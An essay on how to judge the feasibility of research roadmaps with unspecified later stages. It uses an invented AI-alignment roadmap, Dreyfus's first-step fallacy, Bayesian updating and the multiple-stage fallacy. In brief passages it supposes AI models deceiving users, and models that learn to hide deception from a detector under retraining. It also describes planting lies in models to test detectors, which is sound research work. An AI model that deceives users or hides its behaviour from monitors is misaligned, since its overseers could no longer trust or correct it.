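# Judging the feasibility of research roadmaps whose later stages are unspecified

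## Roadmaps, unspecified stages and what feasibility means

A research roadmap is an ordered list of stages intended to lead from present work to a goal. Governments and foundations ask for roadmaps before they pay for long programmes, and researchers write them to recruit colleagues and to decide what to do first. The early stages usually come with a method, a budget and named people, while the late ones are sometimes described in a single phrase. An unspecified stage is one that the roadmap includes without any method for carrying it out. Anyone who funds the programme for the sake of its goal is also relying on these stages to succeed, with far less information to judge whether they will.

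Roadmaps with unspecified later stages are common in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment is a research problem because developers do not write out a modern AI model's behaviour as rules. They train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, until its outputs score well, and it can score well for reasons that they do not know and would not like. Alignment researchers follow many agendas, which are research programmes that each have a stated goal and a proposed way to reach it. Many of the goals concern systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can run the final experiment yet, and even conscientious authors tend to give little detail about the last stages.

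An invented roadmap will serve as the example:

1. Break a small model's internal activity into readable parts.
2. Do the same for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of the day.
3. Tell from those parts whether the model is deceiving its users.
4. Use this to make superintelligent systems safe, that is, systems that outdo people at practically every intellectual task.

Suppose the authors describe stage one in detail and give stage four no more than the line above.

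### Three kinds of gap

A stage's method can be missing in three ways. The gap is a deferred detail if somebody knows the method but has not written it down, an open problem if people can state the problem but nobody has a method, and an unformulated problem if nobody can yet say what would count as a solution. A funder can usually tell these apart by asking the authors what they would do first in that stage and how they would know they had finished. If they can answer both questions, the gap is a deferred detail. If they can answer only the second, it is an open problem, and if they can answer neither, it is an unformulated one.

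In the invented roadmap, whatever the authors left out of stage one is deferred detail. Stage two is harder to label because the small-model method might work on larger models with more resources, leaving only details to fill in, or it might fail, in which case the authors would need a different method. They can't know which until someone tries it, so until then "open problem" is the accurate label.

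Stage four is unformulated because "use this" could mean either of two programmes with different tests of success. With a reliable detector of deception, developers could refuse to release any model that set it off. They could also retrain the model until it no longer did so, which might remove the deception or might only teach the model to hide it. Neither programme would address a system that did harm without deceiving anyone. Removing deception once it is found is also a hidden step in stage four, meaning that the goal requires it but the roadmap does not list it.

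People will disagree about stage three. One researcher calls it an open problem. She proposes that a model deceives when it tells a user something it internally represents as false, to make the user believe it. She can train models to lie about chosen topics, then measure how often a detector catches the lies and how often it flags honest answers as lies. A colleague replies that this test works only because she planted the lies and knows where they are. To test for deception that nobody planted, she would need an independent way to establish what the model internally represents as true, and nobody has said which fact about a network would establish that. The model might also hold inconsistent representations, or mislead people with true statements.

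They could agree about every experiment and still disagree about the label, because each has a different task in mind. Catching planted lies in a frontier model is an open problem, while catching deception in general is unformulated until someone supplies a criterion. Stage four would have to rely on the general version. When a stage has two readings like this, the label should apply to the one that the next stage needs.

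### Feasibility as success if one tries

Political philosophers have thought carefully about what "feasible" means because they often debate reforms that nobody is about to enact. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) defines an action as feasible when the agent has a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. It rejects two simpler accounts, which equate feasibility with possibility or with likelihood. A person with no medical training could complete a delicate brain operation without breaking any law of logic or nature, but the operation is not feasible for him because he would be unlikely to succeed if he tried. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday and miss his daughter's hockey game, yet he could feasibly go, since he would very probably get there if he tried.

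Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), turned the idea into two tests, which Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes in full. The binary test asks only whether a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, rules the outcome out. The scalar test compares outcomes by how probable each is if the agent tries, given soft constraints such as money, institutions and culture, which make success less likely without forbidding it. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the scalar version as a formula:

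SF(O) = P(O | max A)

The feasibility of outcome O is the probability of O given A, where A is the best action open to the agent. In the binary sense, O is feasible if some available action gives it a probability above zero. Making superintelligent systems safe is presumably feasible in this sense, but a funder learns almost nothing from that, so the degree of feasibility is what matters.

The degree of feasibility depends on who is trying and by when. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese today, but she can enrol in a class today, so speaking it is within her power at a later date. Hamlin similarly points out that space flight was always physically possible but was infeasible relative to what people knew in the early twentieth century. For research, then, feasibility is the probability that a programme reaches its goal by a stated date if people seriously try it with stated resources. The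 invented roadmap has a different feasibility for three people over two years than for a large laboratory over twenty. To estimate this probability, forecasters often start from the success rate of a set of past cases, called a reference class, though they disagree about which set to use.

Most of the trouble with the account comes from the word "try". Southwood's *The feasibility issue* gives a counterexample to the account, which he had proposed with Brennan. Suppose the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and someone is drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would easily save the drowning person if he tried, but there is no prospect that he will try. The account implies that the rescue is feasible, which strikes many people as wrong.

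One reply is that Phelps is able to do it but cannot bring himself to. Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, argue that this reply fails on either reading of "bring himself to". If the phrase means acting on a deliberate choice, ability cannot depend on it, because a person can catch a ball thrown without warning but would miss it if he stopped to deliberate. If it means choosing at all, then someone who cannot choose has no way left to perform the action, and it is hard to see in what sense he is still able to.

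That may well defeat the conditional account as a general theory of ability. It matters much less to a funder, whose question is conditional anyway: what would happen if we paid for this and people worked on it? Whether anyone wants to do the work is a separate question, which the funder can answer by advertising the posts. In judging feasibility, Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's own reluctance but counts everyone else's as part of the circumstances. If stage four works only when rival companies adopt the method, their unwillingness lowers its feasibility for the funder, but the funder's own reluctance does not. The question does need a definite agent, one that can try to do something in the required sense, as an institute can. Southwood points out that many groups are not agents, and "the alignment field" looks like one of them, since a loose crowd of researchers perhaps cannot try in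 that sense.

People often give up on research programmes halfway, which raises a related difficulty. *Reply to Wiens* (Estlund, 2015) discusses two would-be authors. Danny drops his book as soon as it becomes hard work, while Claudia works hard but drops hers because she dreads the reviews. The philosopher David Wiens proposed that people are able to do what they would tend to achieve through repeated good-faith attempts, which makes Claudia unable to write a book. Estlund prefers to ask whether she would succeed if she tried and did not give up. He adds a lawyer who writes for months and then reluctantly goes back to the law. It would be odd to call him unable to write a book when he has simply decided against it. Estlund's version suits research better, provided that a programme counts as having failed if it uses up its stated resources and misses its goal. If a programme ends because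 its funder lost interest in the third year, that is little evidence about whether it could have worked.

"Trying" is harder to apply to unformulated stages than to any of these cases. In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) defends the account against the case of an amateur surgeon who succeeds by wild luck, arguing that feasibility concerns intentional action and so requires the relevant skill or a way of acquiring it. Lawford-Smith has a way of learning Portuguese, but nobody knows what skill stage four requires, and all anyone can try at present is to find out what the stage consists of. Its feasibility is the chance that somebody will do that and then carry the stage out by the stated date.

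Silva thinks people can sometimes judge feasibility a few decades ahead, but not five centuries ahead. His best example is a constitutional amendment, passed now, that takes effect in fifty years. Judging its feasibility now is reasonable because the mechanism can work without anyone knowing what happens in between. Stage four has no comparable mechanism, so a probability for it may be worth writing down but should have wide error bars.

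### Feasible and worth pursuing

A low estimate of feasibility does not settle whether to do the work. In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, and *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) applies this distinction to laboratory work. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as true, for instance in deciding whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer. They pursue a theory when they spend time developing it, and they often pursue theories they have less reason to believe than the rivals. Laudan was answering a puzzle raised by Paul Feyerabend. New theories are nearly always less well tested than old ones, so if scientists worked only on the theories they had most reason to accept, no new theory would be developed enough to replace an old one.

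Laudan held that it is rational to pursue the research tradition that is solving problems fastest, even if it has solved fewer so far. Fischer finds this criterion hardly helpful for choosing between new projects, because it provides no way to measure the rate of progress or to weigh one problem against another. The criterion is even less helpful when an agenda's last stage is unformulated. A problem that nobody has stated cannot be counted as unsolved, so the agenda could show rapid progress on the stages it has specified while making none on superintelligent systems.

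Fischer prefers an economic approach, which goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce. It weights the knowledge an experiment might yield by the likelihood of getting it, then compares this expected gain with the cost. Feasibility is therefore one factor among several, so a programme can be worth pursuing now even if it is unlikely to succeed.

A project can be worth pursuing even if it will probably fail, and not worth pursuing even if it is feasible. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, discuss the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. To be worth pursuing, the search needs a method, some likelihood of success, and benefits that outweigh the possible dangers. A search that will probably find nothing can meet those conditions. Physicists showed that they could build nuclear weapons, but there are good ethical reasons to think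 that project was not worth pursuing. Lawford-Smith's rule for outcomes fits both examples. A very good outcome can justify an attempt with poor odds, a minor one needs good odds, and nothing justifies an attempt with no chance of success.

For Šešelja and her co-authors, it is rational for someone to pursue something only if doing so serves a particular set of goals that the person actually has. Defenders of the invented roadmap might say that stages one to three would teach people a great deal about AI models even if stage four came to nothing. That could be true, and reason enough to fund them. Fischer describes experiments that promise a large gain whatever the result, such as the search for the Higgs boson, where physicists expected to learn a lot even if the particle turned out not to exist. But this defence of the roadmap changes the goal. Its defenders should tell a funder who wanted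 safe superintelligent systems that they are now offering knowledge about models, and the funder should compare the roadmap with other ways of buying that knowledge.

### When an incomplete plan is reasonable

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a reason to think that a roadmap can leave its final stages blank without being badly planned. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as elements of plans that are normally partial. Someone who decides in March to spend August in Norway has reason to choose her trains later, because timetables change and reasoning takes time that she needs for other things. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) takes this limit on reasoning time as a starting point for designing artificial agents.

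Bratman's later article *The Stability of Intentions* restates two demands on partial plans. Plans must be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs. The planner must also fill them in over time, with sub-plans at least as extensive as she believes she needs at that point. If it is late July and the traveller has done nothing about her expired passport, her plan has become what Bratman calls means-end incoherent, because she still intends to take the trip but has no means of doing so.

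This fully justifies deferring details, provided the authors supply them in time. It justifies leaving problems open only if the authors still have time and are doing something now to find the missing method. The consistency requirement also applies, so authors who believe they will never find a method cannot plan to use it, though they can plan to look for it.

Bratman offers little help with problems that nobody has formulated. His traveller can tell when she is late because she knows what a complete plan would contain, but nobody knows what would complete stage four, so nobody can tell whether its sub-plans are overdue. Some of them may be already. Suppose the method in stage one accounts for most of a model's activity and leaves a small remainder unexplained. A curious scientist can accept that, but a developer who needs assurance about a superintelligent system perhaps cannot, if the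 remainder could include deception. How complete the readable parts must be therefore depends on what stage four will require, and researchers are choosing their methods for stage one now.

The authors also do not control the timetable. Stage four falls due when somebody builds a superintelligent system, and the companies trying to build one will determine when that happens. Authors who cannot specify the stage can still plan the work of formulating it, with a named person and a deadline, and a funder can check whether that work is late.

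## What early success says about later stages

Suppose a research team finishes stage one of the invented roadmap and can now break a small model's activity into readable parts. The team cites this result when it applies for stage two funding. A funder has to decide how much the result should raise her estimate of the whole roadmap's chances, including the stage described in a single line. AI researchers and their critics have argued about this kind of inference since about 1960. The critics use the term "first-step fallacy" for giving early success too much weight.

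### The fallacy, premise by premise

The name comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he called it unreasonable to aim for translation that was both fully automatic and high quality. Researchers had become optimistic because early programs produced rough output that an expert reader could often follow. Bar-Hillel thought the gap between this output and good translation was still enormous, because researchers had solved the simplest problems and the "few" that remained were the hard ones.

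The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the 1960s, turned this complaint into a general criticism of AI research. The reasoning he objected to runs roughly as follows:

1. A program succeeds at a limited version of a task.
2. The limited version and the full task lie on one continuum, so the program has already covered part of the distance.
3. The continuum runs all the way to the full task.
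4. More work of the same kind will therefore get there.

Success at an early stage doesn't by itself show that the later stages are feasible. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, quotes his brother's joke that this kind of reasoning is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree made progress towards a flight to the moon. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the tree with Mount Everest and points out that the climber does make progress by one measure, his distance from the moon. But he can't cover the rest of the distance by climbing.

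Dreyfus's early targets included STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in the early 1960s to solve algebra problems stated in English. It split sentences at words such as "times" and "equals", treated the pieces as variables and tried to solve the resulting equations. If a reading gave no solvable equations, the program could try another. It still misread "the number of times I went to the movies" as one quantity multiplied by another. Bobrow described STUDENT as a first step towards communicating with computers in ordinary language. But by keeping to algebra he had removed most of the ambiguity that makes ordinary language hard, so the program's success gave little reason to think its method could handle that ambiguity.

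Other researchers of the period worked in "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which they fixed in advance the few features that could matter. They expected to extend their techniques to everyday knowledge, but according to Dreyfus they never succeeded. The micro-worlds left out the problem of relevance. When something in the world changes, a person knows roughly which beliefs to reconsider, but nobody knew how to make a program do the same.

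Dreyfus's most striking example is a robot called Cog. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had built insect-like robots that navigated by constantly checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal map. He and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then set out to build a humanoid robot that would speak and coordinate its hands and eyes. By 2007 Cog was in a museum and, by Dreyfus's account, had achieved none of its goals. Dennett told Dreyfus that the team had been making progress on every goal, only more slowly than expected, and blamed a lack of graduate students. Dreyfus answered that the students would not have left a project that was really progressing, which is a weak argument, since students leave for many reasons. His better point is that the insect-like robots responded to a fixed set of features and so never had to deal with changes in what was relevant. They could succeed completely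 without anyone learning how to make a humanoid robot succeed.

In a 2012 paper, Dreyfus extended the charge to predictions of machines that surpass human intelligence. Müller's *Introduction* (2012) to the same journal issue summarises the warning that it is risky to ignore AI's basic problems on the ground that the systems keep improving. Dreyfus also made the stronger claim that there was no reason to believe human-level AI was possible, and that if it is impossible, it makes no sense to speak of incremental progress towards it.

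### Papert's reply

Dreyfus infuriated some of his colleagues at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968), a mathematician who worked on AI, accused him of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. For example, Dreyfus had noted that a robot took minutes to pick up a block, and he doubted that such a machine would ever play ping-pong. Papert replied that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to change. The experimenters cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press.

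Papert also thought Dreyfus had misunderstood the purpose of early experiments. Researchers run them to find obstacles, so finding some is no embarrassment. He compared Richard Greenblatt's chess program with the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted twelve seconds. The Wrights' great contribution was to give up on an inherently stable aircraft and build one unstable enough for a pilot to control, and someone who only timed the flight would have missed it. In the same way, Greenblatt had designed his program so that programmers could easily understand and modify it.

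Papert argued that a sensible discussion of AI's prospects has to separate four kinds of barrier: things no finite machine can do, gaps in current theory, shortages of money and computing power, and shortages of capable people. He objected that Dreyfus had inferred an absolute limit from experiments so small that a lack of money or people could easily explain their shortcomings. This is a good objection, but it also applies to optimists, because a one-person project on a 1960s computer is weak evidence about what larger projects can do, whether it succeeds or fails.

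Papert defended his colleagues for treating limited successes as signs of how to proceed, which is a more modest use than predicting that they would reach their goal. *Report for "The Reasoner"* (Müller, 2011) describes a conference talk in which the philosopher James Moor warned of a "last step fallacy" in computer ethics, the opposite of Dreyfus's fallacy. People commit it when they refuse to begin work on the ethics of robots because nobody knows whether fully responsible artificial agents will ever exist. Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it guards against both mistakes.

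### What the later record refutes

Later developments in AI counted against the sceptics. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's chess program, and Dreyfus lost heavily. Dreyfus protested that he had only been describing the chess programs of the time, but he had also written that significant advances on problems of this type would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a digital computer that searched through possible moves as Greenblatt's program had, but far faster.

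Translation is an even clearer case. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a child who finds his toy box "in the pen". A reader knows this must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program could work this out, since it would need something like a universal encyclopaedia. Current language models easily get it right. Their developers reached this point largely by training bigger neural networks of one basic design on more text, which is the kind of continued improvement that Dreyfus distrusted.

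These results refute the claims that digital computers could not do such things and that the limit was near. They do not show that people were right to infer later success from the early programs. Language models did not grow out of STUDENT's way of splitting sentences, and anyone who had expected that method to lead to them because of its early success would have been wrong. Early failure can mislead people too. In 1972 Dreyfus declined to discuss Frank Rosenblatt's early neural networks, saying that this line of work had produced no interesting results, but it later led to today's models.

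The invented roadmap also differs from these cases because nobody can yet test a method on a superintelligent system. Developers could test every new translation system on actual translation, so they could see whether the improvement was continuing. An improving score on small models measures only how well the method works on small models.

### Early success in Bayes' rule

Dreyfus and Papert were arguing about how much a piece of evidence is worth, and Bayes' rule makes the question precise. Call a route *working* if the roadmap would reach its goal, and *blocked* if it would fail somewhere, perhaps long after the early stages. The rule then gives

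P(working | success) = P(success | working) × P(working) / P(success)

where P(success) counts the successes that would occur on both kinds of route. Suppose a funder starts by giving the roadmap a 0.30 chance of working, and that the first stage succeeds with probability 0.9 if it does. If the stage would also succeed with probability 0.7 on a blocked route, the calculation is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 0.36. If it would succeed only with probability 0.2 on a blocked route, the result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66.

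| First stage | Chance of success if working | Chance of success if blocked | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Demanding | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

An early success is therefore strong evidence only if the stage would probably have failed on a blocked route. People who commit the first-step fallacy ignore that column of the table. STUDENT would very likely have solved its algebra problems whether or not its method could extend to ordinary English, so its success should have changed opinions very little. Failure at an easy stage is more informative than success, since it lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.13. Funders face the same problem with drugs that do well in early studies and then fail in large trials.

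Repeating an easy success does not add much evidence either. Five independent easy successes would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.60, but successes on five similar small models are not independent. If a blocked route can produce the first success, it can probably produce the other four as well. The progress of language models was better evidence because people used them for tasks that the developers had not selected. A method that worked only on restricted English would have failed as soon as the public started using it.

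### When a sketch can be completed

Research on automated planning includes a formal version of the assumption that a promising outline can be filled in. A hierarchical planner is a program that first looks for an abstract plan, ignoring some conditions, and then adds the actions needed to satisfy them. For example, a robot might plan to carry a box through three rooms without considering whether the doors are open, then work out how to open each door. If it can't open one, it has to return to the abstract plan and find another route.

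Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, study when a planner can avoid abandoning an abstract solution it has already found. A planner never has to do this if its hierarchy has the downward refinement property, which means that whenever a concrete solution exists, every abstract solution can be refined into one. The condition that a concrete solution exists matters for roadmaps, because the property does not guarantee that the goal is attainable.

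The property often fails in practice, so Bacchus and Yang model what happens when a plan at one level can be refined to the next only with probability *p*. Each plan has *B* possible refinements, and the planner tries them until one can be refined to the lowest level. When *p* is 1, there are no dead ends, and a hierarchy can make the search exponentially faster. As *p* falls, search time first rises steeply, then drops once *p* is below about 1/*B*.

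The curve has this odd shape because a dead end slows the search much only if it takes a long time to recognise. If *B* is 10 and a doomed plan has four levels, counting its own, the search examines an expected 1 + 10*p* + (10*p*)² + (10*p*)³ plans before giving up on it. With *p* at 0.05 that is fewer than two, because nearly every branch fails at once. With *p* at 0.5 it is 156, because many branches survive for several levels before they fail. At 0.99 it is more than a thousand, but the planner seldom meets a doomed plan. The worst cases lie in between, where dead ends are both common and slow to recognise.

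Bacchus and Yang also compare two hierarchies with the same refinement probabilities in opposite orders. When no solution exists, the search takes more work if the probability of refining a plan falls towards the concrete levels than if it rises, because the planner builds plans almost to completion before they fail. A roadmap with a dependable first stage and a doubtful last one follows the order that takes more work.

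The analogy is limited because researchers planning stage four lack a planner's complete list of possible actions and its way of checking whether a plan is finished. Researchers can also learn from a failed attempt in ways the model leaves out.

### Stages one and two of the roadmap

The funder should ask whether stage one would have failed if the roadmap were blocked at a later stage. It probably would not have. The method might fail on frontier models, or researchers might never find a criterion for what a model internally represents as true, but they could still have reverse-engineered a small model. So even the 0.7 in the easy example may be too low.

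Stage two is a better test because it can reveal one important obstacle, a method that does not scale. Suppose the funder still gives the whole roadmap a 0.30 chance of success after stage one. She divides the remaining 0.70 into a 0.30 chance that the method does not scale and a 0.40 chance that the trouble comes later. She expects stage two to succeed with probability 0.9 if the whole roadmap works, 0.9 if the trouble comes later, and 0.1 if the method does not scale, since people might mistake a partial result for a success. If stage two succeeds, her estimate for the whole roadmap rises to 0.41, and the chance that the trouble comes later rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Even proof that the method scales would raise her estimate for the roadmap only to 0.43, because it would not resolve the later problems.

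The early work would be more informative if it were designed to fail for the reasons that would stop stage three. One team could secretly train a small model to lie about certain topics, and another could try to identify those topics from the readable parts alone. If those parts leave out whatever produces the lies, the second team will probably fail, and the researchers will learn about the gap with little effort. Success would still be evidence only about planted lies. Nobody can design even this limited a test for stage four, because it hasn't been formulated yet.

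## Multiplying the chances of each stage

So far the funder has worked from a single guess, 0.30, for the whole roadmap. She could instead build that number from its parts. A chain estimate takes the probability that stage one succeeds, multiplies it by the probability that stage two succeeds given that stage one did, and continues to the last stage:

P(goal) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

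This rule of probability holds whenever reaching the goal takes these four stages and nothing else. People disagree about what probability to give each stage and whether the list of stages is right.

Suppose a reviewer gives each of four stages a 0.8 chance of success, which sounds fairly confident. The chance that all four succeed is then 0.41. A colleague points out three hidden steps: finding a criterion for what a model represents as true, removing deception once it is found, and getting rival companies to adopt the method. If each of these also has a 0.8 chance, the estimate falls to 0.21.

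Whether she should multiply again depends on what she meant by the original figures. If her 0.8 for stage four covered everything that "use this" would require, it already included removing the deception and persuading the rivals, and multiplying again would count them twice. If she had never thought of them, 0.41 was too high. She can check her estimates by splitting a stage with a 0.8 chance into two equally hard halves, which should each get about 0.89, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. If someone gives every stage 0.8 however the work is divided, the result will depend mainly on the number of stages.

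### Stages that succeed or fail together

Each stage's chance should be its chance given that the earlier stages succeeded, which is easy to forget. Suppose nobody knows whether people can understand neural networks in this way at all. If the field is tractable, each of the four stages has a 0.95 chance, and if it isn't, each has a 0.5 chance. The funder thinks the two cases equally likely. The whole roadmap has a 0.81 chance in a tractable field and a 0.06 chance in an intractable one, so its overall chance is the average, 0.44. If she instead averaged the two cases for each stage, she would get 0.725, and multiplying four of those together would give 0.28, which is too low.

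The mistake was to use the same average for every stage. Each success makes it more likely that the field is tractable, so her estimates for the four stages should be 0.73, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.89, which multiply to 0.44.

The size of this correction depends on how strongly a common cause affects the stages. If stage four has a 0.5 chance in either kind of field, success in the first three should not raise her estimate for it. Success at one stage can even lower the estimate for a later one. A team might get through stage two quickly by concentrating on the parts of a frontier model that are easiest to read, which would leave more room for deception in the rest of the model and make stage three harder.

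A stage is more likely to succeed if there is more than one way to complete it. Suppose the funder gives stage three, detecting deception, a 0.5 chance and the other three stages 0.8 each, so the whole roadmap has a 0.26 chance. She then learns about another method for detecting deception, also with a 0.5 chance. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.75, and the roadmap's chance rises to 0.38.

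But both methods may need the same missing criterion for what a model represents as true. Suppose researchers find one with probability 0.625, and each method then works with probability 0.8. Each method still has a 0.5 chance on its own, but the chance that at least one works is only 0.60, so the total is 0.31. Adding more methods that need the criterion could never raise stage three above 0.625, whereas five independent methods with a 0.5 chance each would raise it to 0.97. A funder who hears that a stage has several possible solutions should therefore ask what would make all of them fail.

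Developers might also bypass the roadmap by making superintelligent systems safe without reading a network's internal parts. That would raise the probability of reaching the goal but not the feasibility of this roadmap, which is all the chain estimate covers.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, and six such chances multiply to just under 2%. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while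 prediction market prices implied about 75%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it when they list stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply, and end up with a small number. He thinks three things usually go wrong:

- They use unconditional probabilities. Even people who know better find it hard to update far enough on a success they have only imagined. In August 2015 a forecaster could suppose that Trump had won the early states without working out what that would reveal about the voters.
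- They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. Trump collected so many delegates that, as Arbital points out, there was no convention fight for him to win in the "endgame".
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list produces a lower answer. If ten stages each have a true chance of 0.95, the outcome has a 0.60 chance. A cautious forecaster who says 0.8 each time will put it at 0.11. A motivated sceptic has a reason to keep adding stages.

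To agree with the markets in March, a forecaster would have had to give the last two stages probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.8. Yudkowsky says these numbers would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about the dangers of overconfidence.

Arbital concedes that a low estimate in August could still have been reasonable. Suppose Silver had allowed a 10% chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate who would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and a 90% chance that he would pass each with probability 0.45. The average for any one stage is still about 50%, but the chance of passing all six is about 6%. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 59%. Trump's early wins would have surprised a forecaster with this model, who would then have raised the estimate for the remaining stages.

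Silver instead blamed the lack of a statistical model, according to Morris (2016) in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. Silver had converted his "subjective odds" into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which left too little data for a model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model but thought the data had long pointed to Trump. If Wang is right, Silver would have done badly with or without stages, because he neglected the evidence he had. One upset is weak evidence about a method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

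Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was an estimate of the chance that cryonics would work and people frozen at death could one day be revived. Its author, Jeff Kaufman, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that all his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. He had left out alternative routes because he saw only one serious route. He gave the main alternative, reviving the body physically instead of scanning the brain, less than a 0.1% chance. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

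Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine three successes and fully absorb them before estimating a fourth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this could affect the cryonics estimate. If everything went well up to revival, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, in which case most of the later obstacles would be smaller. To allow for this, Kaufman would have had to adjust about thirty probabilities for every way the earlier steps could have gone well.

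Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning altogether. That goes too far, because people also err in the other direction when they don't multiply. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, note that people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In one of their experiments, more experience with the separate events made people's estimates match the true probabilities more closely but did not reduce the overestimation. Someone who finds each of four stages plausible may find the whole roadmap about as plausible, and multiplying shows her that it is less plausible than any single stage.

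Kaufman makes a similar case for the method as a guard against the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own plans will take and how much can go wrong. He points out that companies routinely estimate what fraction of website visitors will buy something by multiplying the fractions who get through each step. These estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate. But the company can count how many of its thousands of past visitors got through each step, while nobody has ever been through stage four of the roadmap.

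### What forecasting experiments found

Few experiments have tested whether multiplying conditional probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. niplav (2024) tried it with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In one prompt, niplav asked the model for only a probability. In another, niplav asked it to list the conditions for a "yes", estimate the probability of each given those before it, and multiply the estimates. The multiplied forecasts did better, with a log score of −0.206 against −0.439 for the direct ones (closer to zero is better). niplav had given the opposite result a 75% chance.

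The experiment does not isolate the effect of multiplying, because the direct prompt prevented GPT-4 from writing out any reasoning. niplav guesses that decomposition made the model think more carefully, and that this outweighed the tendency of multiplication to push estimates towards zero. That tendency may even have helped. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus end in "yes", so a method that lowers every estimate can gain accuracy without any insight into the questions.

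A larger comparison found no benefit from decomposition. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different prompts. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Asking the models to decompose the event worsened the score by 0.007, too little to distinguish from chance. Asking them to use Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.03, a clear effect, so prompting for a formally correct procedure can make forecasts less accurate.

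Bosse and colleagues used decomposition differently and got better results. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions to inform the main forecast. One model researched and forecast the subquestions, and another read the results before making the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data. Neither model multiplied probabilities, and some of the gain may have come from the extra research. But the result supports using stages to decide what to find out. The Forecasting Research Institute used "conditional trees" of questions about AI risk in the same way.

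The most useful evidence on when splitting helps comes from an older study of quantities, *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994). In it, 280 people estimated figures such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some gave a single estimate, and others estimated several components, which the researchers multiplied. Direct estimates of car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and multiplied estimates by a factor of 1.9. For annual immigration from Argentina, direct estimates were better, with errors of a factor of 4.9, compared with 47 for multiplied ones.

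MacGregor and Armstrong explain the difference by arguing that splitting an estimate works best when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors don't all point the same way. Multiplying two components that are each 20% too high makes the answer 44% too high. In the immigration problem, people disagreed about each component as much as about the total, so splitting it only gave them more chances to make errors.

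By this standard, the invented roadmap is a poor candidate for splitting. Researchers can say something useful about stage one and perhaps stage two, but stage four is at least as hard to judge as the whole roadmap. If the funder gives each of the first three stages a 0.8 chance and thinks stage four's chance could reasonably be from 0.05 to 0.8, her estimate for the whole roadmap ranges from 0.03 to 0.41. Nearly all of that range comes from stage four, so judging the other three more carefully would hardly narrow it.

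A roadmap cannot be more likely to succeed than its least likely required stage, however the stages depend on one another. A funder who gives stage three a 0.3 chance cannot consistently give the whole roadmap a 0.4 chance, even if stage one looks promising.

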